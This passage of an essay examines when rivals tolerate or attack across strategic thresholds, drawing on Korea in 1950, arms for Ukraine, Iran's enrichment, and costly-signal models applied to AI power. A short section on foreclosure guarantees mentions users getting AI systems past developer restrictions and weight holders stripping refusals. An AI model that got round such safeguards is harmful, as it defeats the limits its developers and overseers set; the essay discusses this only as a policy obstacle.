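Part of their reasoning was that China had missed its best chance. In August, UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula, and a Chinese attack might have driven them off it. By late October, little of the North Korean army remained. MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, therefore wrote that "the auspicious time for intervention has long since passed". He was right about how little China could gain by fighting, but he didn't consider how much it expected to lose by staying out, which grew as American forces advanced.

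### From the parallel to the Yalu

American troops crossed the parallel in force on 9 October. Mao Zedong had ordered his army into Korea the day before. At Wake Island on 15 October, MacArthur told Truman there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, another chapter of the Army's history, estimates that some 80,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu between 14 October and 1 November.

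South Korean troops captured their first Chinese prisoners on 25 October. A day later a South Korean regiment reached the Yalu, where the Chinese cut it off and nearly destroyed it. On the night of 1 November a Chinese division mauled an American cavalry regiment at Unsan, and General Walton Walker, who commanded the UN forces in the west, pulled his troops back behind the Ch'ongch'on River. Then the Chinese withdrew into the mountains.

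MacArthur's reports changed sharply that week. On 4 November he advised Washington against hasty conclusions. Two days later, when Washington held up his plan to bomb the bridges over the Yalu, he protested that the men and supplies pouring across them threatened to destroy his command. On 8 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, suggested that he might have to re-examine his mission. He refused the next day, arguing that stopping short would ruin his army's morale, tie it down indefinitely on difficult defensive lines and perhaps turn the South Koreans against the Americans. He also compared a British idea of leaving the Chinese a strip of North Korea to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

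The Joint Chiefs thought digging in short of the border was entirely feasible, and perhaps advisable while China's aims were unclear. But they preferred not to recommend a change of plan until those aims were clearer. Meanwhile, MacArthur prepared to attack.

Britain was sounding out other governments on a demilitarised zone in North Korea, according to Papers Past's *Buffer State*, a news report of 20 November. American officials objected to taking land for the zone from Korea alone, because the Koreans would then make all the sacrifices and the Chinese none (Wanganui Chronicle, *U.N. Controlled Buffer State Between Korea and Manchuria Mooted*, 1950).

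On 21 November the secretaries of state and defence met the Joint Chiefs at the Pentagon. The State Department's minutes, *Situation in Korea* (1950), show that they came close to choosing a precautionary limit. The generals agreed that the bank of the Yalu was not worth holding. General Lawton Collins traced a better line on the map, along high ground 10 to 25 miles south of the river. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defence, asked whether MacArthur might withdraw to "a defensible line" without a negotiated zone.

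But Lovett meant that MacArthur should withdraw after reaching the river, and George Marshall, the secretary of defence, wanted political proposals to wait until the offensive had succeeded. Under this plan, the UN forces would have crossed any remaining Chinese threshold before showing restraint. The officials also had little idea of the risk. According to the U.S. Army history, American interrogators had identified six Chinese armies by 23 November from questioning 96 prisoners. MacArthur attacked on 24 November, and the next day a Chinese force of about 300,000 began to drive his army out of North Korea. Seoul fell again in January. The war lasted until July 1953 and ended with a front line close to the 38th parallel.

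Washington did impose one limit on its forces near the Yalu. American pilots could bomb only the Korean ends of the bridges, and when Chinese fighters crossed the border to attack them, the pilots could not pursue them back. The Joint Chiefs favoured allowing pursuit for six or eight miles, but Washington shelved the idea after every allied government it consulted objected.

### Would a halt have kept China out?

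Allen Whiting, in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), worked mainly from China's public statements and troop movements. In his account, the Chinese government feared for its security, tried diplomacy and warnings, and went to war after both failed. He thought a halt at the 38th parallel would have had a good chance of keeping China out.

Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) draws on Chinese sources that Whiting lacked. Chen argues that Mao was leaning towards intervention by August 1950, while UN forces were still confined to the Pusan perimeter, and that Mao also wanted to sustain the revolution's momentum at home and raise China's standing in Asia. If so, even stopping at the 38th parallel might have been too late to keep China out of the war.

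The best evidence on the narrow neck of Korea comes from Mao's telegrams, which Thomas Christensen studied in *Threats, Assurances, and the Last Chance for Peace* (1992). On 13 October 1950, Mao argued that China had to fight because, if the Americans reached the Yalu, they would pin down China's whole north-eastern army and threaten southern Manchuria's power supply. An American promise not to cross the river would have eased only part of this fear, since China would still have had to guard against the Americans breaking it.

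In a telegram of 14 October, Mao set out a plan to build defensive lines north of Pyongyang and Wonsan. If the UN forces stopped at those cities, his army would not attack them for six months. It would train and receive Soviet equipment, then attack once it was clearly superior on the ground and in the air. Zhou (1950) had already sent officers to survey this ground on 4 October, telling them to look only briefly at the area between the neck of the peninsula and the 38th parallel. The Americans would already have crossed the threshold by the time they reached the neck, and Christensen concludes that halting there would have delayed the Chinese offensive but not prevented it.

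This is strong evidence about Mao's intentions in mid-October, but intentions can change in six months, and Mao's had wavered within two weeks. Christensen relied partly on a telegram of 2 October in which Mao told Stalin that China would send troops. A different message from the same days was later found in the Russian archives, in which Mao said that China had better not send them for now. Historians generally think the Chinese text Christensen used was a draft Mao never sent. On 12 October, after Stalin had declined to provide immediate air cover, Mao halted his troops again for a day. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2018) cites Sergei Goncharov's view that Mao finally decided to fight even without Soviet air support, both to protect China's security and to avoid giving Stalin a possible excuse to abandon China in a later war.

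Mao changed his mind so often that he may not have had a fixed threshold for the Americans to cross. A halt at the parallel therefore had a better chance of keeping China out of the war than Chen's account suggests, and a halt at the neck had a small chance. Zhou's exemption for South Korean troops might also have been worth trying. On the day of Zhou's warning, Marshall told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that he wanted as few American troops as possible to occupy the North once the organised fighting was over (Korean War Online quotes the letter).

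Stopping at the neck had another advantage, which did not depend on Mao's intentions. North of it, mountains separated the two halves of MacArthur's army, and they had no physical contact. At the neck they could have formed one short front and prepared for an attack. Stopping there might have come too late to prevent war with China, but it would probably have greatly reduced the losses.

Korea also shows how misleading a delayed reaction can be. Mao gave his order on 8 October, the first clash came on 25 October, and the main attack came a month after that. The quiet weeks in November resembled what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past, a disaster already on its way, though at the time they looked like evidence that China had delivered a warning and withdrawn. In this case, a retreat would still have reduced the damage.

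### Arming Ukraine one step at a time

The governments that armed Ukraine after Russia's invasion of February 2022 moved in small steps and watched for a reaction after each. President Putin had warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences "such as they have never seen in their history". He also ordered a "special regime of combat duty" for his nuclear forces. In practice, this meant extra staff at command centres.

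President Biden set limits on American involvement. The United States would not fight Russia unless Russia attacked it or its allies, would not try to remove Putin, and would not encourage or enable Ukraine to strike beyond its borders. Biden also refused to enforce a no-fly zone, because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other. He warned that any use of nuclear weapons would have severe consequences.

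Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, calls what followed "learning by doing". Washington supplied a weapon, waited to see how Moscow responded, and took the next step if the response was only verbal. The main steps up to the end of 2024 were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles |
| Mid-2022 | HIMARS rocket launchers, without the longest-range missiles |
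| January 2023 | Promise of American, British and German tanks |
| April 2023 | Arrival of Patriot air-defence batteries |
| May 2023 | British Storm Shadow missiles that could reach Crimea; approval of pilot training on F-16 fighters |
| October 2023 | First American ATACMS ballistic missiles, in a shorter-range version |
| May 2024 | Permission to fire American weapons at targets just inside Russia |
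| November 2024 | Permission to fire ATACMS deeper into Russia |

Biden's own limits loosened. Officials who had promised not to enable strikes on Russia later said they would not object if Ukraine carried them out with its own weapons. By May 2023 they said only that they did not support such strikes "as a general matter".

Stein finds that Russia's threats failed to stop the aid but limited its scope and slowed it. She admits that this is an inference, since nobody knows what Washington would have sent if its rival had no nuclear weapons. She also thinks advancing in small steps is risky, because leaders may read too much into their successes. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom she quotes, warns that someone advancing this way will probably not know when they have crossed the red line.

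### The alarm of autumn 2022

The most dangerous period came when Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv and pressed the Russian army at Kherson. American intelligence overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Putin reportedly took no part. Around the same time, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, accused Ukraine of planning to use a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Many in the West took this for a pretext, though Stein reports some evidence that Russian generals believed it.

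The United States tried to find out Russia's threshold by asking. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, and they went through Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which at the time allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no sign of a dirty bomb in Ukraine. American officials also let it be known that they would answer a tactical nuclear strike with conventional weapons, and that the effects on Russia would be grave.

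On 27 October Putin said that Russia saw no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Two weeks later his army withdrew from the city of Kherson, which he had declared part of Russia in September. Russia thus accepted a serious defeat on land it claimed as its own, but its troops left in good order, so the episode is weak evidence of what Putin would have done if Ukraine had trapped them against the river. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence at one point put the chance of nuclear use in such a case at 50 per cent.

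### Were the threats a bluff?

In September 2024 Putin warned that NATO would be at war with Russia if it let Ukraine fire long-range Western missiles into Russia. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) judged the threat more explicit than earlier ones but unconvincing unless Putin escalated.

Biden gave permission in November, and on the 19th Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles at Russia's Bryansk region. Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine the same day. It lowered the declared threshold from a danger to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it treated an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but had none on board, and Moscow told Washington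 half an hour before the launch. Putin claimed a right to strike military sites in the countries whose weapons Ukraine was using, but did not strike any.

Stein had warned in 2023 that if verbal threats failed, Russia's leaders might conclude that they also needed to act. The Oreshnik launch was a controlled step in that direction. Russia may also have reacted in less visible ways. Western officials blamed its military intelligence service for parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024.

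Many critics of Biden think the record proves that the threats were a bluff. In *The Failure of 'Escalation Management'*, a paper from a Kyiv think tank, Solodkyy (2024) argues that Western fears only deepened and prolonged the war. The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* criticises the belief that Washington could control events by fine-tuning its aid. Others point out that Putin had strong reasons not to use a nuclear weapon, including the likely reaction of China and India. The critics say that each delay left Ukraine without weapons when it needed them most. Some accept that caution was right at first, but think it was wrong once Russia had tolerated the early deliveries.

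On the other reading, Russia tolerated the weapons because they came slowly. Each delivery changed the war only a little, and Moscow had time to get used to it. Stein objects that the critics claim to know Putin's mind. Analysts had used similar reasoning to argue that invading Ukraine would be irrational, but Putin invaded anyway.

The lack of a violent response after each step cannot settle which reading is right, because we would expect it on either. Suppose the two readings are equally likely, and that on both a small step has a 99 per cent chance of passing without a violent response. Then no number of quiet small steps changes the odds. We would have learned more from a sudden delivery of everything at once. If it had a 99 per cent chance of passing quietly if Putin was bluffing, and a 70 per cent chance on the other reading, a quiet outcome would raise the chance that he was bluffing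 from 50 to 59 per cent. But the delivery would have had a more than 15 per cent chance of provoking a violent response, and we would have learned fairly little from it.

The stronger criticism of Biden's policy is therefore that, even if the danger was real, supplying weapons more slowly may not have reduced it enough to justify the Ukrainian losses that came with the delay. Neither side of the debate has shown how to measure this.

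### Iran stops short of a bomb

Iran stopped short of building a weapon, but it had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent since April 2021. Reactor fuel usually needs less than 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*.

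In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

For four years this position had led to sabotage and sanctions against Iran, but no open attack on its enrichment plants. Israel began bombing them on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The war lasted 12 days.

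It is hard to say what Iran had done to cross Israel's threshold. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. President Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just run out. But Israel also had a better opportunity to attack than before. Its air raids in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, and its war in Lebanon had weakened Hezbollah, the armed group that Iran relied on to retaliate. Israel's threshold may have fallen towards Iran's existing level of capability, while Iran's programme changed fairly little.

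The attack made the programme harder to monitor. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the war. Afterwards Iran shut them out of the bombed plants, although it let them visit some undamaged ones. The UN restored its sanctions in September. On 27 February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) described the IAEA's report that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before without reaching a deal.

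The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February and hit the same nuclear sites, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026). That fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a rival may attack because it cannot see whether a programme has stopped.

The intense fighting wound down in April, but by mid-November 2026 there was still no settlement, and on 12 November Trump suggested there was no need for a deal. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that on 13 November the agency said it still could not locate or verify the 440.9 kilograms of more highly enriched uranium, or another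 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Inspectors also do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*.

### How close is close enough to bargain?

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having built one. Tristan Volpe, in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), argues that it gives a state bargaining power only at a middle level of capability. A state with too little capability cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one with too much cannot credibly promise to stop, so its rivals have less reason to offer concessions for that promise and more reason to attack.

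Iran fits this pattern in part. In 2013 it was enriching uranium to 20 per cent, and in 2015 it reached a deal that lifted many sanctions and let it keep some enrichment. In 2025 it had far more capability and was bombed. But the United States had left the deal in 2018, which gave Iran reason to doubt American promises. The failure to agree in 2025 may owe as much to that doubt as to the size of Iran's stockpile.

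Volpe's middle range is also in tension with Bas and Coe's finding that deals are least likely between the rudimentary and nearly finished stages. Although Volpe asks when a state can extract concessions and Bas and Coe ask when both sides prefer a deal to waiting, a government deciding how far to enrich would get conflicting advice from them. It also could not use either argument to predict what level of enrichment would trigger an attack.

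Iran's limit was also hard to defend, because outsiders could measure enrichment but could not observe a decision to build a weapon. Some Iranians may conclude that their country should have built and tested a bomb, as North Korea did in 2006. But North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery while it was building its bomb, and Iran might well have suffered the attack sooner if it had tried to build one.

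### Thresholds that nobody crossed

Suppose historians collect 100 crises. In 40 of them a state pressed on, and its rival reacted violently in 10. In the other 60 the state stopped early and nothing happened. A quarter of the states that pressed on met a violent reaction, but the historical record doesn't show how many of the other 60 would have met one if they had pressed on too. If half would have, stopping early prevented 30 violent reactions. If one in ten would have, it prevented six, and the other 54 states gave something up for nothing.

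The 60 are also unlikely to resemble the 40, because states tend to press on when they expect the rival to tolerate it. Crises that end in war attract far more study than those in which a state quietly stopped.

Even a violent reaction does not show exactly where the threshold was. China's entry into the Korean War shows that the UN forces had gone too far by the middle of October 1950, but not whether the decisive step was crossing the 38th parallel or something earlier, such as Truman's decision in June to send the US Navy into the Taiwan Strait. In Iran's case, the attackers' opportunities changed at the same time as the programme did, so it is hard to tell which change prompted the attacks.

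The participants' explanations may be unreliable because they had reputations to protect. After the defeat in Korea, MacArthur insisted that a field commander could not be expected to know that a nation was about to go to war, and that others should have told him. Officials in Washington replied that China's intentions had not been clear enough for a definite judgement. The Army's historians attribute much of the surprise to UN leaders' tendency to discount the warnings they had (Korean War Online gives all three views).

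In another example, Acheson told the Senate in June 1951 that MacArthur had rejected a plan for a buffer zone the previous November, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. But the minutes of the Pentagon meeting on 21 November show Marshall was pleased that Acheson himself wanted the offensive to go ahead. They also show that Acheson said Washington had discouraged the British from pressing for a zone.

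Historians can make this comparison because the minutes are now public. Mao's telegrams took almost four decades to appear, and the Russian version of his message to Stalin took even longer. For the decisions in Moscow in 2022 and in Tehran, Jerusalem and Washington in 2025, scholars still depend largely on intelligence leaks and what participants choose to say.

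## How can a rival be told that a limit is real?

Upland stops at 75 metres and announces that it will build no higher. Lowland's defence minister says the bombers have frightened Upland, and that a few more would make it lower the wall. The intelligence chief thinks Upland is only waiting until its air defences are ready. The foreign minister believes the announcement. Any of them could be right, because Upland would have said the same thing whether it was frightened, waiting or sincere. Zhou Enlai's warning over Korea had the same flaw, since China could have issued it whether or not it meant to fight.

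Upland can answer the defence minister by keeping its army at full strength while work on the dam is stopped. The intelligence chief is harder to persuade, because he needs to see Upland do something it would not do if it were scheming.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to send a *costly signal*, one that an insincere actor would be unwilling to imitate. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both sinks costs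 and ties hands, since it costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning. Bluffing is possible in his model, unlike in Fearon's.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds by asking when the signaller pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats, but Patell and Guest apply all four kinds to promises of restraint. Upland's options might look like this:

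| Kind of cost | When Upland pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | It digs a canal for Lowland's farmers |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | It commits itself to fund a river survey for 20 years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Its leaders stake their reputation on a public promise |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it gets the money back if it keeps its word | It deposits gold in a neutral country |

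Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another with war over some territory. He varied the cost of the signal from 0 to 10 and asked how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. The other three kinds made it more credible at a cost of 10, but not at 2. This suggests that a deposit of gold might make a stated limit more credible, although Quek's participants were judging threats and had nothing to lose if they judged wrongly.

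### When a signal works, and when it fails

Suppose Lowland would sign a river treaty with Upland if it trusted Upland. A restrained Upland would keep the treaty and gain 20 units from it over the years, while an aggressive Upland would break it at the first good opportunity and gain only 8.

If Upland first spends 12 units on the canal, a restrained government still comes out 8 units ahead, while an aggressive one would lose 4. Lowland can therefore trust Upland if it digs the canal. Any canal costing between 8 and 20 units would work, because it would cost more than an aggressive government would gain by imitating a restrained one, but no more than a restrained government would be willing to pay.

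Now suppose the finished dam would let an aggressive Upland dominate Lowland for good, which that Upland values at 1,000 units. The canal would have to cost more than 1,000 units to deter an aggressive Upland, but a restrained Upland would still pay no more than 20, so no canal could deter the first and be acceptable to the second.

When the aim is to prevent an attack, sunk costs may fail even if the prize is small. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival attacks unless the signal reassures it. If Upland would lose 50 units in an attack, a restrained Upland would spend up to 50 to avoid one. An aggressive Upland would spend up to 50 + *V*, because avoiding the attack would also let it exploit the dam for a gain of *V*. Any signal that takes more than the aggressive government would spend is therefore also more than the restrained one would spend. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

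This result assumes that war is equally bad for both types. If a restrained Upland put the harm of war at 80 units and *V* were 20, a signal that reduced its payoff by 75 units would work. But with *V* at 1,000, the restrained government would have to consider war more than 20 times as bad as the aggressive one does.

Tied hands and reducible costs can instead work by changing Upland's incentives. If Upland deposits *m* units of gold that it forfeits if it turns the dam against Lowland, even an aggressive Upland won't use the dam as long as *m* is at least *V*. Lowland still can't tell which type it faces, since both would make the deposit, but it no longer needs to know. The difficulty is that the deposit has to grow with the prize.

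### Promises about future power

Patell and Guest call this the *power-shift problem*, and it affects reputations as well as deposits. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Even a huge deposit might look small once AI had made the economy many times larger. Patell and Guest speculate that the United States could deposit prized historical artefacts instead, because AI would not make those more abundant.

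The other obstacle, which they call the *type-shift problem*, is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. If *p* is the probability of such a change, the rival refrains from attacking only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*_B,

where *c* is what a war would cost the rival and *V*_B is what it would lose by being dominated. Suppose a war would cost Lowland 50 units. If an aggressive Upland could later do 100 units of harm, Lowland can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that Upland changes. If the harm would be 1,000 units, it can tolerate only 5 per cent.

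Few governments could meet that standard for long. American AI policy shifted within days in June 2026, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 2 June an executive order asked companies to submit their models for safety testing before release. On 5 June a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A foreign government that had found those limits reassuring would have had to reconsider.

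### Removing the option

Upland could build its dam without the large gates it would need to flood Lowland's roads. Who governed Upland would then matter much less. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes later aggression very difficult or impossible.

The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack the most threatening capabilities, such as designing superweapons, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even if the government ordered them to. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, because users keep finding ways to get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider a restriction that each system would pass on to the next, but warn that this could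 make dangerous AI harder to correct and lock in a bad rule.

Another proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to retake them by force, but it would have to strike both the host and its own rival at once.

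Other measures would need no new technology. The US government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for secret AI weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming.

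### Why a rival's doubts can help

All this assumes a rival that is certain it will face a dominant and possibly aggressive power. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure. Rival governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up, in which case a promise only has to last until they do.

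Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 5 per cent chance of being dominated. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30 per cent chance that Washington would then abuse it. The product is 6 per cent, so the rival attacks. If modest reassurance lowers the chance of abuse to 20 per cent, the product falls to 4 per cent and the rival holds back. The same reassurance would not prevent an attack if the rival were sure the United States would gain the advantage, because the risk would still be 20 per cent.

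But a rival's doubts may not last. If a breakthrough raised the first two figures to 90 per cent, the total would jump to 16 per cent even though American intentions had not changed. Reassurance that relies on these doubts is therefore weakest when the race becomes most dangerous, so the more durable measures would need to be in place by then.

### The other half of a threat

If Lowland threatens to bomb any dam above 80 metres, Upland must believe both that Lowland will bomb a higher dam and that it will leave a lower one alone. The promise to leave the lower dam alone is an *assurance*. In Schelling's example, the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him.

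Suppose Upland gets 40 units of electricity if it stops and 60 if it builds on, and it would lose 100 units if bombed in either case. It puts the chance of bombing at 50 per cent if it builds on and 20 per cent if it stops. Building on is then worth 10 units on average and stopping is worth 20, so it stops. Lowland now buys more bombers to strengthen its threat. Upland raises its estimates to 60 per cent if it builds on and 45 per cent if it stops, because a country with so many bombers may be planning to attack anyway. Building on is now worth 0 units and stopping −5, so the stronger threat leads Upland to build on.

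Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the *assurance dilemma*. He thinks it helps explain why American threats have worked only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. He found an average of 13 times as many threats as assurances in the National Security Strategies published since 1987.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested part of this argument in a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. Respondents found threats from a more powerful China more believable but trusted its assurances less. A history of restraint made its assurances more credible. This effect ranged from about the same size as the effect of power to nearly twice as large, depending on the statistical model. Survey respondents do not have a country to defend, but some real cases fit these findings. Before Muammar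 Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not push for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against him, which probably made its later assurances less credible.

Pauly proposes three remedies. Lowland could drop its threat to bomb once Upland stops building the dam, even if the two countries are still quarrelling over fishing. It could restrain any ally that might bomb the dam on its own. And it could tell Upland what it already knows about Upland's secret air defences, so that Upland reveals nothing new by admitting to them. Pauly adds that assurances do not have to be perfect, because a target will accept some risk of punishment to avoid a greater risk.

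### One step at a time

Either country can limit its risk by starting with small signals. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War announce a series of small concessions, carry them out on schedule and invite the other to respond in kind. The first side would keep enough military strength to defend itself and make larger concessions only if the other side responded.

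In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within about a week. A rival may not reciprocate, however. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he gave up the moratorium in 1987.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd analysed this kind of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, neither side knows whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it. A trustworthy side can prove itself with an early concession that is small enough for it to bear the loss if the other side exploits it, but too large for an untrustworthy side to make just to gain trust.

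A simple example shows how the size of the steps matters. Upland offers Lowland ten concessions worth 10 units each, and after each one it waits for Lowland to scrap some bombers. A predatory Lowland loses 12 units each time it scraps them, but a frightened Lowland loses only 3, because it wanted them only for defence. A predatory Lowland will take the first concession and stop, since it would lose 12 units to gain the next 10. Upland has then lost 10 units and learned that Lowland is predatory.

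Now suppose Upland offers four concessions of 10 units and a final one of 60. A predatory Lowland can get the last four, worth 90 units in total, for 48 units' worth of bombers, so it will cooperate until it has received the final one. Gradual restraint works badly if the last step matters far more than the rest, as it would if the final step in an AI agreement let one side gain a decisive advantage.

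In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr suggests that the United States and China could start by formally promising not to launch pre-emptive attacks on each other's AI programmes. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they could build further measures on them.

### Signals from AI companies

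Companies can send all four kinds of signal. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives examples for governments and companies. Public commitments to test models tie the sender's hands, and investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Long-term checks on the use of AI chips are an instalment cost. Research into models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost, because the sender may recover the expense later. The report also warns that companies may see these costs differently from governments, and that a foreign official may misread the signal.

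A more recent example is withholding a product. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. The decision lost Anthropic potential sales, but it also drew attention to the company's most capable model, and a critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* dismissed the company's warnings as hype.

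*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends asking how easily a company could fake a signal. Faking the model's skill would have been fairly hard, since Mozilla, one of the partners, found and fixed 271 issues in its Firefox browser while testing the model. But the model's skill is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions, because a rival can't infer from it whether the company would also hold back if a competitor were about to release an equally capable model. The same question applies to the pauses that several companies announced in 2026.

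### Checking instead of trusting

If Lowland can inspect the dam, it has less need to judge Upland's character. Inspection also makes penalties more effective. Suppose an aggressive Upland could gain 20 units by secretly diverting water, but would lose a deposit of 25 if inspectors caught it. The deposit deters Upland only if the inspectors have at least an 80 per cent chance of catching it. With only a 40 per cent chance, the deposit would have to be at least 50.

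The United States and the Soviet Union relied on inspection when they agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors could count and measure what came out of the gates without having to know what the other government intended.

Verification is harder for AI. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe for it and that there are no others. Even after inspectors approved a model, someone with access to its weights (the numbers that training produces) could easily remove its refusals. To rule out a secret model, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. The developer would also want to hide the methods that made its models so capable.

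Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where to attack. If Upland lets Lowland's engineers into the dam to confirm its height, the engineers can also find the best place for a bomb.

Inspectors must also discover a breach while the rival can still respond. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted enrichment so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for a bomb. If a developer could turn an approved AI model into a forbidden one over a weekend, a monthly inspection would come too late.

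## Do competitors hold back together when the threshold is uncertain?

Good inspectors can show each side whether the other is holding back, but both sides still need a reason to hold back. That reason may be weak when they share a danger and nobody knows how much restraint would avert it. In Diekert's model, several users of one resource usually overused it. Experiments with real money also suggest that restraint is difficult under these conditions, and in one, a little uncertainty was enough to ruin cooperation.

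### Ten people and a threshold

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students at a German university. The students played in groups of ten, and each could buy poker chips for the group. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. If all ten bought 15 chips, each would go home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

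Players first announced how many chips they meant to buy, though nothing bound them to it. Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In four other versions of the game, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range around 150 after everyone had paid:

| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
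| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; 1 group slightly reduced its risk | 18% |

Individual incentives can explain why cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the range grew by only 5 chips at each end. Suppose the other nine players have done their part, and you are considering the last chip needed to reach the top of the range. It costs €1 and earns you €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip removes a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, which is worth €1.50 to you. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip removes only a one-in-twenty chance, which is worth €0.75. You gain by buying it only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

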